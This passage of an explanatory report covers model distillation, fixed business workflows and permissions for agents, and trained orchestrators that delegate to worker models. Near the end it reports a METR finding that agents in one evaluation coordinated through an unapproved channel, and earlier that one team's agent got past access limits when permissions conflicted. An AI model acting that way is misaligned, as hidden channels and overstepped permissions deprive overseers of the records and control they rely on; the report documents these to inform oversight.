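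Xiaomi changed the distillation step for MiMo-V2-Flash. A student that only imitates finished examples never practises recovering from its own mistakes, so Xiaomi had the student write its own answers and let a specialist, the teacher, score every token:

feedback = log(teacher's probability of the token / student's probability of the token)

Suppose the student is working out 7 × 8. It gives "54" a probability of 0.5 and writes it, but the maths teacher gives "54" only 0.05. The feedback is log(0.05 / 0.5) = −2.3, so training makes "54" less likely. If the student had written "56", which it gives a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives 0.8, the feedback would have been +1.4. A check on the final answer gives one score for the whole solution, so it doesn't show which step went wrong. Xiaomi also adds such a score, multiplied by another number that its engineers choose, to the teacher's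 feedback.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash* team reported results on 12 tests, of which these are half:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Hard general requests (Arena-Hard) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
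| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student beat its best teacher on eight of the 12 tests, mostly by less than a point. The see-saw effect is smaller with this method but still present, so Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all fields is too strong. In web research, the student gained less than a third of the teacher's advantage. In creative writing, the best teacher was the student's own earlier version, and the student scored 3.9 points below it.

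Nvidia tried to limit such losses in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier version of the student as the teacher in areas that no specialist covers, according to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026). Xiaomi's creative writing result suggests this may not always be enough.

### Distillation compared with joint training

DeepSeek dropped joint reinforcement learning for its next model. V3.2 had combined specialists with a joint stage, but for V4 the company replaced that stage entirely with distillation from more than ten teachers. The training program minimises a weighted sum:

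loss = w₁ × gap(student, teacher 1) + w₂ × gap(student, teacher 2) + …

Each gap measures how far the student's probabilities are from one teacher's, and DeepSeek typically weights each gap by the importance of the specialist. DeepSeek claims that this largely avoids the performance loss that joint reinforcement learning often causes.

Other developers have also trained specialist models and distilled them into one. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) says that good results in all the model's fields were hard to get with joint training. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model small enough to run on a device such as a phone, gives two reasons for distilling specialists. Joint training has to reconcile updates that may compete, and training on one field after another may make the result depend on the order. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes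 merging five specialists by distillation rather than by averaging their parameters, because averaging can disrupt what each has learned.

Xiaomi, by contrast, trained MiMo-V2.6 on coding, visual design, tool use, cybersecurity and other tasks in one large run. The larger of the two models improved from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, and also got better at office workflows and visual design. Xiaomi then used distillation to add skills that are hard to grade automatically, such as scientific research and developing long games. The finished model scored 71.9 on DeepSWE, so adding these skills seems to have done little harm to its coding.

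The two companies' results don't settle which method is better, because they come from different models, data and graders. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) compares the methods more directly, on four tasks with a specialist for each. Ordinary distillation quickly approached the specialists' average, then stopped improving. Joint reinforcement learning improved more slowly but ended higher. Based on the differences the paper reports, the specialists averaged about 44.7 and joint training reached 47.7. The paper's own method reached 58.8 by using each specialist only to strengthen the parts of the student's error signal that pointed in the same direction as the specialist's own training.

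This is evidence that distillation does not always work best, but the experiment deliberately tested teachers weaker than the student, and copying a weak teacher holds a student back. DeepSeek and Xiaomi train their specialists to be teachers, so their students should be able to reach a much higher level. The result also suggests that developers could reasonably use distillation to bring a model quickly up to its teachers' level, then reinforcement learning to improve it further.

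### Setting the weights

In both joint training and distillation, engineers must decide how much weight to give each objective. Each batch in the MiMo-V2.6 run contained 1,568 tasks, and Xiaomi decided that 68% of them should involve coding and 3% should involve following the context supplied. Xiaomi needed a special scheduler to keep to these shares, because some kinds of task took up to 66 times as long to attempt as others, and the quick ones would otherwise have filled the batches.

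In distillation, a student model can end up unbalanced even when engineers give every teacher model the same number of tasks. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) reports this for Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. Feedback from the instruction-following teacher varied several times as much as feedback from the maths teacher, so it dominated the student's training. The student gained little of the maths teacher's advantage and did no better overall than a student taught by the best single teacher.

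Suppose the instruction teacher's scores typically range from −3 to +3 and the maths teacher's from −0.5 to +0.5. With equal numbers of tokens, the instruction teacher has about six times as much influence on the parameters. The researchers divided each teacher's feedback by its measured spread, which improved the student. Most of the gain came from reducing the weight on the instruction teacher's feedback. Fixed weights close to the measured ones worked about as well, so a team could have found good settings by hand.

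*Open-MOPD* (2026) traces similar imbalances to differences in answer length, how far ahead of the student each teacher is, and out-of-date feedback. Engineers can measure and correct for all of these, but they still have to decide whether a one-point gain in mathematics is worth as much as a one-point gain in creative writing.

### The old practice inside the training process

DeepSeek-V4's training closely resembles the traditional way of building a system. Engineers give separate models limited targets, then choose the numbers that combine them. They also decide which teacher handles which task. In MNN-Pocket, for example, a label on each training example selects one of four teachers. In *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for engineering work, each attempt receives feedback only from the teacher for its category. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026)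 explains that such training requires deciding which teacher is relevant, how much weight it gets and what happens when teachers conflict. Engineers make much the same decisions when they combine models in a running product.

This approach has some of the same benefits as the depot's. Xiaomi points out that its design is modular, so a team can add a new teacher without rebuilding the rest of the process. Coding and search teams can also work in parallel, each with its own graders.

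One objection to this comparison is that the specialists are not really narrow and don't stay separate. DeepSeek's maths specialist begins as a copy of a general model that has already learned from trillions of tokens of text. Its narrow objective only adjusts these broad abilities, whereas the depot's address reader had nothing else to draw on. After distillation, all the skills share the same parameters, so training on one task can improve performance on another. Xiaomi found that reinforcement learning on coding tasks also improved its model's mathematics and general reasoning. The student's results are weaker evidence of this, since it beat its best teacher by 4.1 points on hard general requests but by only a fraction of a point on most other tests.

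In a later experiment, Xiaomi trained a model with four harnesses (the code around a model that manages its tools and memory) and tested it with three others. Its average score with those three rose from about 50% to 66%. All the tasks were software tasks, so the result shows that coding skill carries over to new tools, but not whether it carries over to new subjects.

Interference between skills is further evidence that shared parameters matter. Training a general model to search the web can change the parameters it uses to write stories, whereas retraining the depot's address reader cannot change the time predictor's parameters, though it might result in the predictor receiving unfamiliar addresses. Sharing parameters therefore has drawbacks as well as benefits, which explains why developers train specialists separately before combining them.

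Each view is right about a different stage. Developers still train models separately and use human judgement to combine them, but the practice has changed form because the released model has no separate parts. The lack of separate parts makes faults harder to repair. If DeepSeek-V4 gets a maths problem wrong, DeepSeek can give the same problem to the maths teacher. If the teacher also fails, the engineers can improve its training, and if it succeeds, they can look for a problem in the distillation. But because they cannot insert a better maths teacher into the finished model, they have to retrain the shared parameters and then check whether the model's coding and writing have changed.

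## Business agents with fixed workflows

After developers merge their specialist models into one general model, the businesses that use it often divide its work again. An insurer might run the same model as a policy checker, a records reader and a letter writer, each with its own instructions. Like the message screener in Anthropic's guide, these roles have narrow jobs but not narrow objectives. People still decide which roles to use and in what order. If they keep the order fixed because models are unreliable, better models will make the fixed order unnecessary. But better models do not change who is responsible when an insurer wrongly refuses to cover an operation, so some of the structure might last.

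### How one model becomes several workers

Suppose the parcel depot uses a general model to answer complaints, and wants no refund above £50 without a manager's approval. It can put this rule in the written instructions that the model receives with every message. The model will usually comply, but a persuasive customer might still get it to offer £80. The depot can also leave refunds off the model's list of tools, the functions that the surrounding software runs at the model's request. The model could then promise a refund but couldn't pay one. Or the depot can set a permission, so that the payment software rejects any refund above £50 even if the model requests it.

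Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found businesses using all of these methods. They interviewed 20 teams that had built agents for real users, and surveyed other developers. Six of the 20 teams gave their agents read-only access. One such agent diagnoses faults in live software and proposes a plan, which engineers then carry out. Another team gives its agent the same access rights as its user, but reported that the agent can get past these limits when tools and documents have conflicting permissions. About half of the surveyed systems had written instructions of fewer than 500 tokens, but 12% had instructions of more than 10,000, often because teams had kept adding exceptions and policies.

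Fourteen of the 20 teams used models as the developer supplied them. Further training takes a lot of work, and a team may have to repeat it whenever the developer replaces the model. Even a system that relies on written instructions can depend on how a particular model responds to them. One team kept old models running alongside new ones because upgrades can break its workflows, much as a better time predictor could disrupt the depot's corrected rule.

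### An insurance request in three steps

One of the 20 systems helps clinicians prepare requests for treatment and get an insurer to approve them. Its builders fixed a sequence of coverage lookup, medical-necessity review and risk identification, and the model completes each step by itself. Suppose a clinic wants approval for an MRI scan of a patient's knee. The sequence in the table is the real system's, while the details of the request are hypothetical:

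| Step | What people fixed | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage lookup | This step comes first and must find the policy's rule on the treatment | Which clause applies to a knee scan |
| Medical-necessity review | The review must use the insurer's criteria, such as six weeks of physiotherapy first | Whether "physio since early March" in the notes meets the criterion |
| Risk identification | This step must list anything that could lead to a refusal or a loss | Whether a missing date or a contradictory note matters |

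The model can't skip the necessity review when a case looks obvious, which protects patients and the clinic from one kind of mistake. But a strictly fixed sequence works badly when something unexpected happens. Suppose the last step turns up a note that the patient changed insurer a week ago. A clerk, or an agent that chose its own steps, could go back and look up the new policy, but this model can only flag the problem for someone else.

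The team also uses a model to score its confidence in each result. Experts review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest. If the system handles 1,000 requests a day and marks 100 as doubtful, nurses might check those and 5% of the other 900, which is 45. If 2% of the 900 are wrong, the sample will catch about one of the 18 errors. Over several weeks, the sample gives a good estimate of the error rate, but it prevents few errors. The team may learn about the others only when an approval is late or someone loses money.

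### How businesses built agents in 2025

Pan and colleagues began with technology companies in their professional networks, then widened the sample to cover other sectors, company sizes and regions. Fourteen of the 20 systems were in full production and six were in a final pilot. The researchers recruited developers for the survey through two industry events, an online course and social networks, and received 306 valid responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot. Every question was optional, so most of the published percentages come from fewer than 86 systems.

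Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used structured workflows, some with more than 20 subtasks. Only one let its agent explore without such constraints. That agent moves programs to a newer version of Spark, a data-processing system. It works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software where mistakes do no damage, and its changes must pass rigorous automated tests.

Sixty survey respondents said how long their agents run before a person intervenes. In 68% of cases the agent ran fewer than 10 steps (the paper sometimes says "at most 10"), and in 47% it ran fewer than five. Even if the 60 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure would be about 57% to 80%. The number of steps also does not establish whether people or the agent chose them. A 20-step workflow can follow an order that people fixed, and an agent that stops after eight steps may have chosen them all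 itself.

Practitioners said they limited their agents mainly to keep them reliable and to let experts check the work, but also because of complex problems, delays and plans that vary from one run to the next. Errors compound over a run, as they do along a pipeline. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from errors, it completes ten steps correctly 90% of the time but 100 steps only 37% of the time. With 99.9% reliability per step, it would complete 100 steps correctly 90% of the time. Reducing errors tenfold would therefore let a company leave an agent running for about ten times as many steps before stepping in.

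Many teams also lack a good way to test whether an agent would do better with fewer fixed steps, which gives them good reason to keep those steps. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check outputs and 52% used a model as a judge.

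Pan and colleagues' study has important limits. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, with a few in Europe, and developers described their own systems. The researchers looked for systems that had reached users, so they saw few cases in which a freer design, or a fixed one, had failed. They collected the data between April and November 2025, when teams were using models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They first published the study that December, and the revised version of 2026 uses the same data, so its percentages still describe 2025. The researchers treat their results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is, and say they are working on direct audits of deployed systems.

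### Compound systems, workflows and agents

In a 2024 essay republished by AIhub, Zaharia and colleagues argued that the best AI results increasingly came from compound systems, which use several interacting components, such as repeated calls to a model, a search engine or other tools. They expected these systems to remain the best approach.

One of their reasons was that developers can improve some tasks more easily by changing the system than by training a bigger model. Suppose a model solves 30% of programming problems on each attempt. If a program can recognise a correct solution and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a success rate of:

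1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

Training a model that solves 83% of problems on the first attempt would probably cost far more. Other reasons given for using a system included fresh information and control. A trained model is limited to its training data, but a system can look up newer information and restrict the search to files that a particular user may see. Restricting access matters most for insurance, since a clinic can't rely on a model to keep one patient's records out of another's request.

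The essay defines compound systems so broadly that its forecast could come true even if people stop designing workflows, because a single model that can call a search engine at any point also counts. Zaharia and colleagues also compared the trend with self-driving cars, where they said most leading systems had several specialised parts. The comparison is weaker now that Waymo trains its main parts together. Zaharia later co-led *Measuring Agents in Production*, so the study is not fully independent support for the essay, although its answers came from engineers at other companies.

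Anthropic's guide, also from 2024, advised developers on when to use a fixed workflow and when to use a self-directing agent. Workflows give predictable, consistent results on well-defined tasks. Agents suit open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps are needed, but they cost more and their errors can compound. The insurance system combines the two. People fixed its three steps, and the model works out how to complete each one.

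The guide also advised developers to start with the simplest solution and add complexity only when it clearly improves results. In 2024, that often meant one call to a model or a short workflow. As models improved, some teams followed the same advice and dismantled their workflows.

### Teams that removed their own steps

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, has an internal agent called d0 that answers employees' questions about company data by writing database queries in SQL. The original version had 17 tools, including ones for finding connections between tables, planning the analysis and checking the query's syntax. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools*, published in December 2025, says engineers had to add a patch for every unusual case and recalibrate the constraints for every new model.

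They replaced most of this with a tool for running bash commands, the text commands that programmers use to search and read files. The agent now reads the company's documentation of its data and works out its own approach. Vercel calls this a single tool, but the published code also keeps the one that runs SQL queries. It lists the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both versions:

| Measure | With the old tools | With file access |
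|---|---|---|
| Questions answered successfully | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |

The result is striking, but five questions are very few for an agent that, according to AI Council's *We Solved Agent Building*, handles more than 1,200 requests a day. The whole difference in success comes from one question that the old version failed. That question took 724 seconds with the old tools and 141 with the new ones. If the averages include it, the new version was about 2.6 times as fast on the other four questions, compared with 3.5 times overall. Vercel's step counts are inconsistent. It gives an average of about 12 for the old version, but the failed question alone took 100 steps, so the average over five questions should be at least 20.

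Alation, which sells software for cataloguing company data, also replaced a set of cooperating agents with a simpler design. The company's *Delete All the Code* reports that putting better models into the old system "delivered no lift", because its structure kept them from using their new abilities. This fits Sutton's pattern, since steps that made up for a weaker model's faults held back a stronger one. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, suggests watching compound systems for early signs of what leading models will later be able to do.

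Removing specialised tools can also go wrong. A month after Vercel's first post, Vercel's *Testing if "bash is all you need"* described a test by the evaluation company Braintrust, in which agents answered questions about software projects' bug reports and proposed changes:

| Tools | Accuracy | Average tokens | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database | 100% | 155,531 | 45 seconds |
| Bash commands | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | 401 seconds |
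| Simple file search and reading | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | 126 seconds |

Part of the gap came from faults in the test. Some commands timed out, and five questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. The gap narrowed considerably after the two companies fixed these problems, though they gave no new figure for bash alone. An agent with both SQL and bash was the most reliable. It often ran a query and then searched the files to check the result, so it used about twice as many tokens as SQL alone.

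The results of the two tests are compatible, because d0 uses bash to read documentation and still uses SQL to get the numbers. In both tests, people gave the best agent a few general tools that suited the task, and the agent chose the order of steps itself.

Vercel's engineers also kept two things that a better model would not replace. The agent still queries the company's data through a read-only schema, so it cannot alter the records. It also depends on documentation, written by people, that defines the company's measures and describes how its tables connect. Vercel said that without good documentation, the new design would only produce bad queries faster.

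Some of this documentation contains information that no model could infer, however well it reasons. If a manager asks how many parcels were on time, the answer depends on whether the depot counts a parcel as on time if it reached the door when nobody was home. CS145's *Case Study 1.3*, a page from a data course, reports that a model's score on questions about Anthropic's own data rose from 21% to 95% once people had supplied agreed definitions, directions to the relevant documents and a set of tests. The figures are second-hand, but the large gap suggests that much of the difficulty lay in missing information.

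Even with newer models, a business that acts on their answers still needs a way to catch errors. *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) tested models on 201 questions about the data of the database company ClickHouse. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, was right 76.6% of the time.

### What became of ChatGPT's router

Companies that run chatbots have to decide which model answers each message. A component called a router can make this choice automatically, for example by sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons at length. Engineers choose which models are available, but the router selects among them while the system is running.

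OpenAI made a router central to ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The system had a main model, a reasoning model and smaller versions of both (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the router as a way to spare users a confusing list of models. But the router stopped working for part of launch day, and Altman said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to VentureBeat. Some users found the router's choices opaque, and others suspected OpenAI of using it to save money. The company soon let people choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes, The Decoder reported.

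The router increased the share using reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. But reasoning models can take minutes to reply, and the router reportedly reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. Those users also lost a safety function that had sent messages from people in distress to a reasoning model.

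Paying subscribers kept the router for longer. In March 2026, OpenAI moved automatic switching into a settings menu, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* shows that in June 2026 the quick model could still pass hard questions to the reasoning model unless the user had turned this off.

By the end of October, paying users with access to GPT-6 had a slider to set how much the model thinks. One model, GPT-6 Sol, handles every setting from Instant to Extra High, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The Pro setting uses a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and business customers still have an option that adds thinking automatically. When OpenAI introduced the slider with GPT-5.6, it said choosing more effort should feel like the same model taking longer, not like a switch to another model.

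OpenAI therefore removed most of this routing by merging the models it had to choose between. Users now make the remaining choice themselves, within limits that OpenAI sets for each plan. For example, free users get a smaller model however hard their question is. Some form of routing will probably continue because models differ in price. One team in *Measuring Agents in Production* sends simple subtasks to small models and complex reasoning to powerful ones, and would have reason to continue as long as the powerful ones cost more.

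### Which limits better models will remove

Steps that tell a model how to solve a problem are the most likely to disappear. Vercel removed tools for planning and for finding connections between tables, and its agent apparently got better. The survey also suggests that many of the limits on agents exist because models are weak. When asked about their greatest challenge, 38% of respondents chose technical performance, which includes reliability, 17% chose compliance and user trust, and 3% chose transparency and governance. But only 29 people answered, and the question was about difficulties in development, not reasons for using a fixed sequence of steps. A team that had dealt with compliance by giving its agent read-only access might not have ranked it as a challenge.

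Permissions are more likely to last, because the need for them does not depend only on how often a model makes mistakes. Companies restrict competent employees too. A skilled accountant may need a second signature on a large payment because the company wants protection against fraud and a record of who approved it. An agent that reads messages from outside the company also has to deal with people trying to mislead it.

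Accountability is also a reasonable argument for a fixed sequence. If every insurance request goes through the same three steps, an auditor can compare cases and confirm that each patient got a necessity review. An agent that chooses its own path might handle two similar patients differently. But the clinic could get most of this benefit by specifying what every finished request must contain: the relevant clause, the evidence of need, a list of risks and the name of the nurse who approved it. The agent could then gather these in any order, and return to the policy if it found that the patient had changed insurer.

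Human approval will probably become less frequent even where someone remains responsible. Suppose nurses spend five minutes checking each of 1,000 requests a day, or about 83 hours. That work could prevent 50 mistakes if 5% of requests contain an error, but only one if 0.1% do. At the lower rate, most clinics would start checking only a sample unless the law or the insurer required more. Pan and colleagues think human involvement could last as a deliberate design principle, but by this arithmetic it is more likely to last for expensive or irreversible decisions than for routine ones.

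Most of the fixed ordering in the 2025 systems therefore seems to reflect weak models and the difficulty of checking their work. How soon developers drop it will depend on the checks as well as the models. The team moving programs to a new version of Spark could already let its agent explore, because automated tests catch many mistakes before they do harm. The insurance team has no comparable test for whether a scan was necessary, so it has reason to keep its three steps longer, even if both teams use the same model.

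## Models trained to delegate to other models

Engineers can set the order of steps in an insurance workflow in advance, but other requests vary too much for that, so developers let a model plan the steps. Some developers now train models called orchestrators specifically to plan steps, and these models take over much of the integration that engineers used to do.

### How an orchestrator hands out work

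Suppose a shop asks the depot whether it can deliver 60 gift boxes around town by noon on Saturday, and what it would charge. An orchestrator might divide this into three jobs: finding which vans are free, estimating how long the round would take, and looking up the shop's agreed discount. It gives each job to a worker, which may be a different model or another copy of the same model.

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, list four things that an orchestrator has to specify for each worker. For the worker that estimates the time, they might be:

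| Part | What the orchestrator supplies |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Estimate how long two vans would need to reach these addresses, starting at 8 am |
| Context | The 60 addresses, and the finding that two vans are free |
| Tools | The time predictor and the road-closure notices, but not the payment software |
| Model | A cheap one, since the time predictor does the hard part |

The order of work depends on the context each worker needs. One worker has to wait for the report on the vans, while another can already look up the discount. If the orchestrator leaves out the number of vans, the first worker may assume there are three. If it passes on everything, including last year's emails from the shop, the worker has to find the useful facts among many irrelevant ones.

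The orchestrator then has to merge the answers and check that they are compatible. One worker might correctly report that two vans are free on Saturday, although the second only returns at 9:30. Another might correctly calculate that two vans leaving at 8 would finish by noon. If the orchestrator combined these answers without noticing the conflict in times, the depot would miss the deadline.

Merging workers' results seems to be the hardest part of delegation for current models. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks of eight kinds, such as tracing the cause of a software failure or writing a long survey from several papers. The orchestrators had to rely on their workers because they could not use tools or solve the tasks themselves. The best, GPT-5.4, averaged 50.5 out of 100 and the weakest 25.2. A language model also graded how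 the orchestrators had worked, and they did worse at merging results than at dividing or assigning the work.

### Instructions, examples and rewards

The simplest way to get an orchestrator is to tell a general model to act as one. Ruan and colleagues did this first. With Gemini 3 Flash, their system fixed 82% of a set of real software faults, while the best of the four other agent programs they tried with that model fixed 64%. But telling a model to delegate does not always help. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the orchestrator fixed 76% and a simple single-agent program fixed 84%.

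They then improved the orchestrator in two ways. In one, another model read records of past runs and rewrote the orchestrator's instructions. This raised the orchestrator's score on GAIA, a test of questions that need several steps and tools, by about 3 points and cut the cost by 18.5%. In the other, they trained the orchestrator to imitate expert examples of delegation, which raised its GAIA score by 11.5 points.

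Imitation teaches an orchestrator to delegate as shown in the training examples. With reinforcement learning, the orchestrator tries its own ways of dividing the work, and training makes those that led to good results more likely. It can find methods that no example shows, but the training program has to determine which decisions to credit for the reward.

### Was it the plan or the worker?

Suppose the depot's orchestrator picks the north van for an urgent parcel to Mill Road, and the van arrives late because a bridge on its route is closed.

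If the orchestrator had one worker read the closure notices and pass its findings to a second, which then calculated the times, the plan was fine and the first worker may have missed the notice about the bridge. If it had both work at once, the second calculated the times without knowing about any closures, so the plan was at fault even if the first worker found the notice. The training program receives the same score in both cases, because it measures only whether the parcel was late.

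Say that the careful plan leads to the right van 60% of the time, since the first worker often misses notices, and the hasty plan 30% of the time. The training program tries each plan once and favours whichever succeeds:

- The careful plan succeeds and the hasty one fails in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of comparisons.
- The hasty plan succeeds and the careful one fails in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%.
- The plans do equally well in the remaining 46%, so training learns nothing.

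The worse plan therefore comes out ahead in more than a fifth of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. Repeated attempts make this error less likely. With 20 attempts at each plan, the expected difference of 30 percentage points is twice its standard error, but every attempt requires running all the workers again.

Training the workers at the same time makes this harder. The second worker might do its sums correctly and still be penalised because the plan it was given left out the closure. The best plan also changes whenever the workers do. Many developers therefore freeze the workers' parameters and train only the orchestrator. The orchestrator can learn to avoid an unreliable worker or have another one check its results, but this training does not make the worker more reliable.

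Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, describes two difficulties that longer runs add. One final score has to cover more decisions, so it carries less information about each. And when the orchestrator creates an extra worker, the run does not show what would have happened without that worker.

A direct remedy is to go back to the decision and try the alternatives. In *E³-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this during training by keeping everything up to a chosen decision, making the decision again and rerunning the rest. They froze the workers and scored each decision on its later results, its cost compared with the alternatives, and whether the plan could run.

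Their score for results also allows for luck. It is the probability that a decision's true success rate is higher than that of an imaginary decision that was tried equally often and always failed. One success in one attempt scores 0.83, four in four score 0.996 and one in four scores 0.78, so a perfect record counts for more when it rests on more attempts. The method beat the strongest alternatives by 0.7 to 3.8 points across seven benchmarks. This modest gain was consistent across two different sets of workers.

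### Sakana AI's Conductor

The Conductor, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is a small model that learned to direct much larger ones. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) started with a 7-billion-parameter language model and gave it seven other models to direct, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and some smaller models with published parameters.

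The Conductor reads a question, reasons about it and writes three lists of equal length. The first contains the subtasks, the second the number of the worker for each, and the third the earlier answers that each worker may see. In one example, the question asks for a program that counts the sections of a list containing every distinct value in it:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask | Develop an efficient method | Write the method in Python |
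| Worker | Model 2 | Model 0 |
| Earlier answers it may see | None | All |

The software runs up to five such steps and returns the last worker's output as the final answer. The Conductor gets a reward of 0 if the software cannot read its lists, 0.5 if the lists are readable but the answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. Training compares several plans for the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If four plans earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, their standardised scores are 0.9, 0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. The unreadable plan scores far below the others, so early in training the model mainly learns to produce usable lists.

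This design avoids part of the credit problem. The Conductor writes the whole plan before any worker starts, so training rewards one decision per question instead of a long series. Distinguishing a good plan from one that succeeded by luck still requires trying many plans. Training took 200 rounds on 960 problems in mathematics, programming and general reasoning, all with known answers.

Early in training, the Conductor assigned sensible subtasks but rarely had one worker check another. Later it used planners and checkers, and it matched the number of steps to the question, typically using one or two for multiple-choice questions and three or four for hard programming problems. A smaller version with 3 billion parameters learned to choose the same workers but did worse. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's better instructions, so the Conductor's skill was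 partly in explaining the work, not just in choosing the strongest model.

They compared the Conductor with the best results they could find for each worker alone, using as much reasoning as it liked:

| Test | Conductor | Best single worker |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 94.1 | 93.5 |
| Real-world reasoning (RLPR) | 44.8 | 42.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.9 | 82.9 |
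| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 93.3 | 90.8 |
| Programming with libraries (BigCodeBench) | 37.9 | 37.5 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 87.5 | 84.8 |

The Conductor came first on all seven tests, but by less than three points each time. Its lead was much larger when every model had a limited budget. On the last three tests in the table, it averaged 61.9 with limited budgets, compared with 52.3 for the best single worker. With unlimited budgets, the averages were 72.9 and 68.6. Letting one strong model think for longer could therefore provide much of the same improvement.

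The Conductor also beat four earlier ways of combining the same seven workers. Some of these pick a single model for each question, and others use arrangements that people designed, such as several models answering in rounds. MASRouter chooses from a set of human-designed teams and typically uses four or five models and roles, while the Conductor averaged three steps. Only one of the four cost less to run than the Conductor. They are fair comparisons for a general method, but none is a workflow that engineers have spent months adjusting to one business, so the result does not show whether a trained orchestrator would beat such a workflow.

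Nielsen and colleagues call the training end-to-end, although the error signal stops at the Conductor. The workers keep what their own developers taught them, and they communicate in text that people can read. Sakana's engineers chose the workers, the five-step limit and the reward. But nobody at Sakana decided that programming problems should have a planner and a checker, the kind of decision the insurance team made by hand.

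### Moonshot's agent swarm

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trains the orchestrator in Kimi K2.5 to run many workers at once. The orchestrator can create a worker at any point during a task, rather than listing all the steps first. According to Moonshot's own report on the model, the workers' weights stay fixed during this training.

An orchestrator rewarded only for right answers might never learn to delegate, because clumsy early attempts at delegation tend to make its answers worse. Moonshot therefore adds two bonuses. Zhang gives the reward as:

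reward = performance + λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × finished subtasks

The first bonus encourages the orchestrator to use several workers at once. By itself, it would also reward creating workers with nothing useful to do, so the second bonus depends on workers completing their subtasks.

The λs are combination weights, and engineers could easily get them wrong. Suppose each part of the reward runs from 0 to 1. With both weights at 0.3, a wrong answer reached by delegating can earn at most 0.6, less than the 1 for a right answer reached without delegating. With both at 0.6, the wrong answer could earn 1.2. Moonshot reduces the weights in stages, so that the orchestrator first learns to delegate and its reward then depends increasingly on whether the answer is right.

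The company also measures whether dividing the work saves time. Its count of "critical steps" includes only the longest branch of each parallel stage. If four workers take 10, 12, 15 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 40 steps, not 77. Splitting the 40-step job would reduce the count, but adding a fifth worker for one of the short jobs would not.

Moonshot reports that K2.5 can use up to 100 workers and 1,500 coordinated steps, and that K2.6 can use up to 300 workers and 4,000 steps, or about 13 steps per worker instead of 15. These maximums do not show that 300 workers give better answers than 30. Zhang notes that most academic experiments involve only 10 to 100 steps, and that Moonshot has not published enough for others to reproduce its training.

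In the independent test by Gao and colleagues, K2.5 ran more workers at once than any other model but did not save the most time, and its average score of 32.8 put it ninth out of ten. It did well at tracing software failures and in a treasure hunt that required workers with different roles. The test used its own harness, and K2.5 might do better in the one Moonshot trained it for. Still, the result suggests that training a model to use many workers does not make it good at using them in every setting.

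K2.5 is the clearest public case of a commercial model trained to coordinate other agents. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also let agents work in parallel, and Anthropic has described 16 copies of Claude building a C compiler together. When Zhang surveyed the field in May 2026, neither company had disclosed whether it trains its models to coordinate agents or only instructs them to.

When hundreds of agents share a task, people depend on records of the agents' messages to follow what happened. Those records are complete only if every message passes through a monitored channel. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in one evaluation had coordinated through a channel nobody had approved, so developers cannot assume that agents send all their messages through approved channels.

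### When several agents beat one

The best controlled comparison so far found that teams help a great deal with some work and do serious harm to other work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. They compared one agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents whose answers the software simply joins together
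- workers under an orchestrator
- equals who debate
- a mixture of the last two.

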